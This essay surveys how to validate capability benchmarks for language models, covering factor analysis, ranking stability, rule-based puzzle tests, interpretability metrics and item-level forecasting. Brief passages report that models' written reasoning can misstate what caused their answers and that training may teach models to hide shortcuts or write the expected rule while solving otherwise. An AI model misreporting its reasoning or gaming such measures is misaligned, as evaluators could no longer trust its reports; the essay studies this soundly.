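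*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes to take the network from a theory of human abilities. In that theory, reasoning correlates with working memory, so a model with a very high reasoning score and a very low memory score would be a warning sign. It could mean that the reasoning benchmark measures something else, or that reasoning doesn't depend on working memory in models as it does in people. Cronbach and Meehl say that an unexpected correlation can't by itself show whether one of the tests or the theory is at fault.

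### GSM8K as an example

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, assess GSM8K as a worked example. Its designers describe the content clearly, as grade school problems with basic arithmetic, and say these are useful for probing informal reasoning. The problem writers started from varied prompts, and other people checked their work. This is good evidence that the benchmark covers school word problems. But the problems also test reading comprehension and calculation. The designers gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark doesn't provide one, so the same model can get different scores depending on whether the tester adds one.

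Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, provide evidence on agreement and separation. They ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, including GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark, MathQA. To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's *τ*, which without ties is

*τ* = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

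GSM8K and MathQA had a *τ* of 0.55, so they put about 78% of the pairs of models in the same order. Their average *τ* with four common-sense benchmarks was higher, at 0.64. If GSM8K and MathQA both measured a distinct mathematical ability, they should have agreed more with each other than with the common-sense benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues then trained every model on practice questions for each benchmark before testing it. The *τ* between GSM8K and MathQA rose to 0.84, while their average *τ* with other subjects was between 0.66 and 0.77. The earlier mismatch therefore probably arose because some models had trained more on one kind of question than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for the same two benchmarks, using a method that needs no separate practice questions.

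Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics questions, although contamination has probably raised scores. They want a clearer argument before anyone treats it as a measure of logical reasoning. That seems right, because the best evidence for GSM8K is about its content. Their assessment lacks evidence about outcomes outside the test. A useful study might test whether models with higher GSM8K scores make fewer mistakes when they tutor children or check invoices.

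### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also reviewed benchmarks in general. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini removed the ones that looked irrelevant, and 29 experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what it was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring, and what its designers claimed. The table shows how common some good practices were.

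| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Picks at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Uses statistical tests or reports uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

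Even where designers gave a definition, it was contested in nearly half of the cases. At least 27% of the benchmarks used items partly because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, the school mathematics competition. Students take it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score therefore wouldn't show how a model handles larger numbers.

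The percentages are approximate, since two reviewers independently assessed only 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 53.4% may also be too high, because it includes designers who only argued that their tasks resemble real ones. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. It also doesn't test whether benchmarks that follow good practice predict anything better than the others do.

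### Estimating hidden abilities from scores

If many models have taken many benchmarks, researchers can look for patterns in the scores. The usual tool is factor analysis, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes as

*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* is the list of one model's benchmark scores, *f* is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, or factors, and *e* is error, such as the effect of a confusing question format. *L* is a table of loadings, which show how strongly each score depends on each ability. If two benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning and a history quiz does not, both benchmarks should have high loadings on the same factor, and the quiz should have a low loading on it.

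Researchers can't observe *f*, so they estimate it from the correlations between benchmarks. In the simplest case, where there is one ability, the errors are unrelated, and all quantities are on a standard scale, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, give a correlation of 0.72. The method finds loadings that reproduce all the correlations as closely as possible, but researchers have to name the factors themselves. Calling one of them "reasoning" is a judgement based on the benchmarks that load on it.

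### Why one general factor appears

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. Language models show the same pattern more strongly. One component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 language models on ten benchmarks.

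A general factor can appear even if the models have no general ability. Suppose two abilities have nothing to do with each other except that both improve with a model's size:

*A* = *s* + *a* and *B* = *s* + *b*,

where *s* is the effect of size, and *a* and *b* are unrelated. If *a* and *b* each have a variance of 1 and *s* has a variance of 4, the correlation between *A* and *B* is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Among models of the same size, it is zero. In the same way, shoe size and vocabulary go together among children of different ages because both increase with age.

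There is evidence that size has this effect. Kearns reports that Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models and found that the largest of three factors correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Krakauer adds that models share much of their training data, that later models tend to be better at everything, and that developers work to raise scores on known benchmarks.

Developers of the leading models rarely publish their models' size, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. The main analysis covers 96 configurations (models at particular settings) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The largest of three factors, a general factor, accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and release date explained about half of the differences between configurations on that factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from the scores, the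 factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points. The general factor therefore partly reflects newer models being better across the benchmarks, but it remains large after accounting for release date.

Zhu also asked whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work measure a separate ability, but they didn't form a factor of their own. Three factors did predict scores on a held-out work benchmark slightly better than one did with the simple linear methods that predicted best. With methods that use decision trees, one factor predicted better. Three factors also helped predict the academic benchmarks. These results suggest that models differ in more than one way, but not that doing paid work is a distinct ability.

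The general factor may be getting weaker. In Krakauer's data, the main component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived. But the earlier group has eight models and the later one only four, and Krakauer describes such results as provisional.

### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns tried to separate size from ability by adding a second equation to the factor model:

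*f* = *w* log *n* + *u*

*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *n* is the number of parameters, *w* is how much each ability grows with size, and *u* is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. Because of *u*, two models of the same size can differ in ability. Size affects scores only through the abilities, but scores also include error, so models with the same abilities can score differently.

Scores don't rise in a straight line as models grow. They start near the level of guessing and flatten out near 100%. Kearns assumed the S-shaped curve that test designers use for people:

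score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*α*(*θ* − *β*))),

where *θ* is the ability, *β* is the difficulty of the task, *α* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* is the score from guessing. On a yes-or-no task, a model whose ability equals the difficulty would get 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 75%.

Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. The scores came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested models with openly available weights. The table compares three of his four versions of the factor model. RMSEA measures how badly a version fits the data. AIC also measures fit but adds a penalty for complexity. Lower is better for both, but AIC values can't be compared between original and transformed scores.

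| Version | Shares of the largest factors | RMSEA | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72%, 16% | 0.088 | not comparable |
| S-shaped curve, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 | 222,038 |
| S-shaped curve, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 | 218,743 |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the first row was a stand-in for size, and that including size exposes it as an illusion. The second row is a problem for that conclusion because the dominant factor had already broken up in a version that used the S-shaped curve but did not include size. Adding size improved the AIC, which shows that size helps to predict the scores, but made the RMSEA slightly worse. Size also still accounts for between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three main factors.

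Kearns then tested predictions. He estimated the models' abilities from 18 tasks and used them to predict scores on the remaining one, repeating this for all 19. In each case, he fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores and tested it on the top 20%, much as someone might try to forecast stronger models from weaker ones. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model and 1.473 for an earlier method by Ruan and colleagues, which makes no allowance for measurement error. With size alone, it was 3.561. (These errors are on the transformed scale, not in percentage points.)

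Hidden abilities therefore predicted new scores much better than size did. The evidence that Kearns's structured model is better than Ruan's version is weak, and Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). About 70% of the difference comes from one task, "Temporal sequences". The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if the two methods were equally good, it would still do better on at least 12 about 18% of the time.

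The data also limit what the model can show about current systems, because the leaderboard closed in March 2025 over its tests' failure to cover newer abilities in reasoning and acting as an agent. All 19 tasks are multiple-choice. Many models on such sites are modified copies of one another, so the sample of 4,395 provides less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would. In a study using the same leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Kearns also acknowledges that his data can't show what causes what. These results don't establish that the factors are real abilities, though separating size from ability is a sensible aim.

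### Do rankings hold up better than scores?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and one of Zhang's co-authors, thinks people have been looking at the wrong number. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He explains why in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Statisticians recommended keeping test questions private, but researchers put them online and competed on them for years. The field progressed even though this should have made the results worthless.

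Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over to new data even though scores do not. His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. Models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in only ten classes. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

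Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to language models. Developers train them on different and often secret data, so a worse model may be better prepared for the test. Leaderboards also combine many tasks, which can make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's rank on three tasks, and the lowest total leads. Model A beats B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points to B's 5. Two weaker models then join, ranking between B and A on the third task and below both on the others. A now has 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 points, so B leads with 5, although neither model has changed.

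Equal training can reduce the effect of unequal preparation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it raised the average *τ* across all 24 benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. But the resulting scores show what a model could do after further training, not how well it works as released, and outsiders can't freely retrain a closed model. Much of the agreement may also reflect that larger models do better at most things. The largest models in the experiment had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and after equal training a single component accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

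Even a stable ranking wouldn't show that the top model understands anything. If ten students have memorized different amounts of the same answer book, any exam with questions from the book will rank them in roughly the same order, even if none of them understands the subject. Similarly, if all models use the same shortcut and the larger ones use it more reliably, their order will be stable on every benchmark where the shortcut works. A ranking can show which model has more of an ability only if other evidence shows that the benchmark measures that ability.

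Hardt's claims are compatible with this. In the abstract of his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he warns that test performance gives a skewed picture of capabilities, "especially when comparing humans and machines". Rankings are most useful for choosing a model. To find out whether the best model understands a subject, people need to see how it does on questions where known shortcuts fail.

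### How to build and report a benchmark

Designers should first write down the claim they want the score to support. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends stating whether the claim is about a criterion, which testers can measure directly, or a construct, such as reasoning. If a company wants to know how often a model processes its invoices correctly, it can test the model on a random sample of invoices and needn't mention reasoning. Designers who want to measure reasoning should define it, say what they leave out, and score its parts separately.

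Bean and colleagues' other recommendations cover the whole life of a benchmark. In practice, designers should:

- choose items systematically from the full range of relevant tasks, and explain the limits of any they reuse from older benchmarks or exams;
- test reading, answer format and background knowledge separately, so that a failure in one of these doesn't count as a failure of reasoning;
- include reworded versions of questions, keep some items private and check for contamination;
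- report uncertainty and analyse the errors that models make;
- explain why the tasks and scoring fit the definition.

Designers should also say in advance which existing benchmarks theirs should agree with and which it should differ from. Because nearly all scores rise together, agreement alone is weak evidence. Also comparing models of similar size or release date makes the results more informative. Zhu recommends checking both whether a group of benchmarks forms its own factor and whether several factors predict the group's scores better than one, since these tests can disagree. Designers should choose further checks based on their main worry. If they worry that results won't carry over to the real world, Transformer's *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* suggests making the tasks more realistic.

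Developers who publish scores need to describe how they got them. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies released four major models in one week with very little information about the prompts, tools, surrounding software or sampling behind their coding scores.

A score of 80% on 250 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 250), or about 2.5 percentage points, so its 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way. If another model scored 83% on a similar test, that would not show that it is better. When both models answer the same questions, comparing their results question by question can detect smaller differences.

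Designers should name a benchmark after its contents unless they have evidence that it measures something broader. GSM, for example, stands for "grade school math", which describes the questions without specifying what a model needs to answer them.

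## Scoring models on how they reach their answers

Cronbach and Meehl advised testers to watch how people do a test, but most benchmarks record only a model's final answer. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell gives the cautionary example of Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and was usually right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was watching for small movements that people made without noticing when he reached the right number. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Scoring a model's method as well as its answer could catch such cases, but only if testers can find out what the method was.

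### Asking the model for its rule

The simplest way to find out how a model reached an answer is to ask it. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using puzzles from the ConceptARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers built the 480 puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and meant them to be easy for people. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

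The researchers asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the new grid and the rule. They then judged whether each rule used the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or didn't fit them at all. In one puzzle, Claude gave the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that represents their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but the digits are arbitrary, and Gemini's new grid was wrong.

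An unintended rule can also produce right answers. In another puzzle, the solver must find which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom. Claude looked for the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This works on every test grid for that puzzle, but it would fail on a similar one where the bottom shape wasn't the least dense.

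The table shows the results when models received the grids as text and could run code. The last column is the share of right answers multiplied by the share of those that came with the intended rule.

| Solver | Right answers | Of these, intended rule | Of these, unintended or wrong rule | Right answer and intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 44% |
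| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 44% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 54–68% |

o3 scores higher than the human participants on answers alone, but the participants are probably ahead when the rule must also be the intended one. The participants' range is wide because the researchers could not classify the rules for 19% of the participants' correct answers. If those rules were like the others, the participants' figure would be about 67%.

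When the models received pictures instead of digits, their accuracy understated how often they gave the intended rule. o3 got 29% of the grids right but gave the intended rule for 40%. It often misread the picture, for instance by getting the grid size wrong.

The comparison with people is weakened because they saw the grids as pictures. If they had received them as text, they might also have used the digits as a shortcut. The classification seems fairly reliable, since pairs of raters agreed on about 85% of a sample of rules. But when the researchers gave each model the same tasks three times, its rule fell into the same category every time on only a little over half of the tasks. The figures therefore describe a model's tendencies rather than a fixed method for each puzzle.

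It's also uncertain whether a model used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases, but a rule can match an answer without having produced it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1 matched its answer to 36 + 59, although it hadn't carried anything. But that explanation is very common in its training text. Hardly anyone explains a pile of shapes by their density, so a model that had found the intended rule would have little reason to give that explanation instead.

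Another experiment supports the view that models rely on the digits. When the researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, the older benchmark on which ConceptARC is modelled, fell from about 79% to 65%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the symbols were harder to read.

### Testing whether a model can use its rule

Grading rules by hand is slow, and graders can disagree. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) instead asked models to write the rule as a program, which a computer can check on hundreds of grids. The benchmark, named after potemkins, also tests four other uses of the rule: telling valid examples from invalid ones, making a new example, repairing a broken one, and working back from an output grid to a possible input.

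On 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, five models produced the right grid 63% to 89% of the time, but they passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that passes each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, will pass all five only 44% of the time. But models with similar accuracy can differ on the combined score. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced similar shares of right grids, yet Gemini's rate of passing all five tests was 20.6 percentage points higher. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. The researchers don't report how people would do on the same tests.

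Models reportedly often write a correct rule and then contradict it. When a model's program fitted a puzzle's examples but another of its answers was wrong, the program and that answer agreed only 21% of the time. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a wrong answer nearly always conflicts with a correct program. The figure mainly shows that most errors did not come from consistently applying a slightly different rule.

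It's also unclear whether running five kinds of test reveals more than repeating one kind. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed, running five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one test repeated five times. Without the test of making new examples, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%.

Testers can also check a model's rule without asking the model to state it, by setting more grids per puzzle. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses ten. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen had either a perfect rule or no rule for each puzzle, it would have solved all ten grids on about 63% of them. If it had made random errors equally often on every puzzle, the figure would have been about 1%. The actual result suggests that models have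 usable rules for some puzzles and apply others unreliably.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity grouped puzzles more by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by the concepts the designers intended. A model may therefore have a general idea that differs from the intended one, and a benchmark that rewards only the intended rule would give it no credit.

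### Which words drive the answer

Some questions depend on a single word, so testers can check whether the model reacts to that word. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, used perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text unlikely. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*<sub>1</sub> + log *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*),

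where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to token *i* after the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8.

The researchers put pairs of sentences, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", into a prompt with correct labels, then swapped the sentences so that the labels were wrong. A model gets the item right if the correctly labelled prompt has the lower perplexity. If it does so for the expected reason, most of the difference in perplexity should come from "herself" and "himself", which the researchers call pivotal tokens. For example, if the perplexities of the pivotal tokens differ by a total of 6 between the two prompts, and those of all other tokens by a total of 4, the pivotal tokens account for 60% of the difference.

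In tests of four small open models, the pivotal tokens mattered more than other tokens but did not account for the whole difference. On some tasks, the models were very accurate but did not show the expected pattern. On two grammar tasks, the pivotal tokens contributed at most 50% under a stricter measure that subtracts the effect of a typical token.

Prins and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates a model's linguistic skill. But expecting one word to explain everything is too strict. A model predicts each token from all the earlier ones, so an unexpected "himself" can reasonably change what it predicts next. The method is also hard to apply to questions without obvious pivotal tokens, such as a long physics problem in which almost every number and condition might matter.

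### Checking self-reports against known changes

A model's report about its own workings is hard to score because testers usually don't know whether it is true. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) solved this by changing part of a model's internal activity and then asking the model whether anything had changed. In sham runs, Ferrara asked the same question without changing anything, so a model that always answered yes would do no better than chance.

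In more than 78,000 measurements on open models, no model could reliably report the changes. Given one run with a real change and one sham run, the models' reports would pick out the real one 50.07% of the time, about what chance would give. A simple probe of the same internal activity detected changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. Ferrara also trained a copy of one model to report such changes, and it judged all 100 real changes and all 100 shams correctly. The test can therefore detect this ability when a model has it, and the ordinary models had the necessary information but did not report it.

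These models had at most 15 billion parameters. Ferrara notes that Lindsey had found larger models that sometimes detected a concept inserted into their activity, with no false alarms in 100 sham runs. A model that can't detect such a change might also still give a fairly accurate account of how it solved a problem. Even so, the result is a good reason to check such accounts before accepting them.

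### Written reasoning as evidence

The steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer are better evidence of how it reached that answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the steps help to produce the answer. They can expose a shortcut, as they did when Claude wrongly classified the story about Adu's flower as a standard false-belief test. But the steps can omit something that affected the answer.

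Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reports what caused its answer by planting a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the tester adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a multiple-choice question. If the model chooses B with the hint but another option without it, the hint affected the answer, and a complete account of the reasoning would mention it. Ferrara cites earlier research in which models' written reasoning systematically misreported what caused their answers. Karvonen and colleagues also found cases of misleading reasoning without planting any hints.

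A model's written reasoning is more useful for detecting a bad method than for confirming a good one. If a model writes that it is guessing from the format of the options, its answer is weak evidence of knowledge. But a hint or a shortcut may have decided the answer even when the written steps look sound.

### Scoring circuits

Testers with access to a model's internal activity don't have to rely on what it writes. They can propose a circuit, a subset of the model's parts, and measure how much of the model's behaviour it explains. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), compares methods for finding circuits. It runs a model on a question and on a changed version with a different answer, then keeps the circuit's activity from the original question and replaces all other activity with that from the changed one. If the circuit accounts for most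 of the behaviour, the model should still give its original answer.

Let *m* be how strongly the model prefers the original question's answer to the changed question's answer, measured before it converts its scores into probabilities. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *N* is

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m*(*N*) is the preference of the whole model working normally and *m*(∅) is its preference when the researchers have replaced every part. Suppose *m*(*N*) is 4. With every part replaced, the model in effect answers the changed question, so *m*(∅) might be −4. If keeping only the circuit gives 2.4, then

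*f* = (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8.

The circuit recovers 80% of the difference, a score of 0.8 on a scale where 0 means it recovers nothing and 1 means it matches the whole model.

A circuit that contains the whole model always scores 1, so the benchmark measures *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It calculates two scores from these measurements. The area under the curve of *f* is larger for circuits that help the model do the task. The area between the curve and 1 shows how far the circuits depart from the model's behaviour, so lower is better. A circuit that leaves out parts that cause mistakes might do better than the model, with an *f* of 1.2, which would improve the first score but worsen the second.

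On the second score, the best all-round method got 0.00 for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B but 0.22 for the harder set of school science questions. Random circuits got about 0.75 on both. The method therefore accounts for simple arithmetic much better than for the kind of question usually found in benchmarks.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable changes in how researchers measure faithfulness often produce significantly different scores. MIB uses the same questions, replacements and formula for every method, which at least makes the results comparable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well in a later competition based on MIB.

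High faithfulness doesn't mean that the model uses a good method, because a circuit that carries out a crude shortcut can score 1 if the model relies on that shortcut. To score the method, testers also have to say which steps a good one would contain and look for them in the model. Another part of MIB does this for addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so a person carries a 1, but 30 + 47 requires no carrying. If researchers have found the features that represent the carried 1, replacing their values in the first sum with those from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is how often such predictions are correct.

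A model could do badly on this test and still add by a sound method, as Haiku does when it combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. Testers would have to accept any sound method, including ones no person uses. They also have to find the right features first, and in this part of MIB, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

### Predicting a model from an explanation

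Testers can check whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do, which researchers call simulatability. This check doesn't require them to list the good methods in advance. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes simulatability from faithfulness in a broader sense, which is whether an explanation is consistent with how the model reached its decision.

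*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in two phases. A predictor *P*, which can be a person or another model, sees a question *x*, the model's answer *y* and a changed question *x*′, and guesses the answer to *x*′. The predictor then guesses again with the explanation *e*:

guess 1 = *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

guess 2 = *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′).

If the guesses are right 60% of the time without explanations and 75% with them, the explanations improve accuracy by 15 percentage points. Without the first phase, when no explanations are given, the explanations would get credit for answers that could be predicted without them.

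Karvonen and colleagues built a large test of this kind from models' unexpected behaviour, much of it in response to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range for a short function with parameters called "max" and "min". Its answer for randomNum(10, 2) was 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". A person who knew that the misleading names caused the error could predict that renaming them would fix it.

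The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. In some trials, Claude could also use one of three tools that read the other model's internal activity, including a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. This result is not evidence against the circuit methods in MIB, because the researchers did not let Claude change anything inside the other model. Making such changes would have come close to running the experiment Claude was supposed to predict.

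Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict their own behaviour. The models improved, but other models trained on the same data predicted that behaviour equally well. Neither this result nor Ferrara's is evidence that a model can report on its own workings better than an observer can.

For a benchmark, it may be enough that a model's explanation lets a tester predict its answers on new inputs (simulatability), even if the explanation doesn't reveal the mechanism behind them. Gemini's rule about colour digits implies that recolouring shapes of equal size can change which ones it removes, while the intended rule about top and bottom objects implies that recolouring has no effect. A tester can recolour the shapes and see which prediction is right.

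### Standards for explanations

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that studying a model's internal workings could become a form of testing in its own right. For this, claims about how a model works have to be falsifiable, meaning that a test could show them to be wrong. They also have to be reproducible across repeated runs and different inputs, and to predict what the model will do in new conditions. The researchers rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards.

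| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which decide by way of concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, or which tokens a model draws on | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The ratings are judgements, with no stated threshold for a "yes". The "no" for sparse autoencoders has some support from an experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. The "yes" for probes seems generous, since probes for truth often fail on new tasks or instructions. The table also has no row for circuits, although the researchers think methods that intervene in a model tend to produce more falsifiable claims.

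Even a reproducible result can have several explanations. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and must choose a masculine or feminine form. In its training text, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads to the masculine form could represent "doctor" or "male", and both explanations fit all the data. Only the first would mean that the system assumes doctors are men. More text of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, but a sentence about a male nurse could. If the neuron is active there, it is responding to "male".

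### Access, cost and training to the test

Outsiders can't use most of these methods on closed models. MIB and Ferrara's test require access to internal activity, and the perplexity test requires the probability of every token in the prompt. An outside tester can still ask a closed model to state its rule and check predictions by editing prompts. The developer can run the internal tests, but other people have to trust the developer's account of the results.

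Some of the methods are cheap enough to use widely. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that investigating one behaviour costs about $1 to $2. At that price, one investigation for each of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam would cost $2,500 to $5,000, which a large developer can afford. Cheaper models can do the work for less than a tenth of that. Grading rules by hand and measuring the exact effect of every connection in a model are harder to scale up. The measurement takes a separate run for each connection, and Mueller and colleagues could do it only on their smallest models.

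A more serious problem is that developers may train models to look good on a measure of how they reach their answers. If training penalizes a model for shortcuts that it mentions in its written reasoning, the model may learn to take them without mentioning them.

Rewarding a model for stating the intended rule carries the same risk, because the model may learn to write that rule while still solving the puzzle by the colour digits. It is safer to reward the model for answering correctly no matter which digits the tester assigns to the colours, because it then can't do well by relying on the digits.

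## Predicting where a model will succeed and where it will fail

An average score gives the same forecast for every question. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, the school mathematics competition, so a forecast based only on that score gives it a 79.8% chance of answering the easiest question correctly and the same chance on the hardest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use this example in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* to argue for forecasting results question by question. They add that the average is a poor predictor of performance even on other mathematics benchmarks.

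### How well people forecast models

Earlier studies suggest that people don't predict a model's successes and failures much better than an average score does, even though they can tell easy questions from hard ones. Zhou and colleagues summarize these studies in the supplement to the version of their paper that Nature published in April 2026. In one, by Carlini, people forecast GPT-4's results only slightly better than chance. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan found in 2024 that people who had already interacted with a model tended to overestimate how well it would do next, particularly with larger models and when the stakes were high. They argued that the best model is the one whose successes people can forecast most reliably. A 2024 Nature paper that Zhou wrote with a different group found that people's forecasts became less reliable as models became more capable.

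Those studies tested models that are now old, but results from 2026 suggest why the problem persists. Kelly and colleagues compared people's accuracy with that of 18 recent models on 19 kinds of simple task. The kinds that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Someone who predicts a model's results from how hard a question would be for a person will therefore often be wrong. However, the researchers wrote all the prompts to make models fail, so the reversal may be weaker for questions in general.

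### How ADeLe describes items and models

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), predicts a model's results from what each test item requires. It rates each item on 18 scales from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday customs. The other two are atypicality, or how unusual the item is, and volume, which depends on how long a fully competent person would need. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* gives short definitions of all 18. A separate number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

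For each scale, the researchers wrote a rubric that describes every level and gives three example items for each. The story of Sally's marble might get a 4 for working out what others think and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good.

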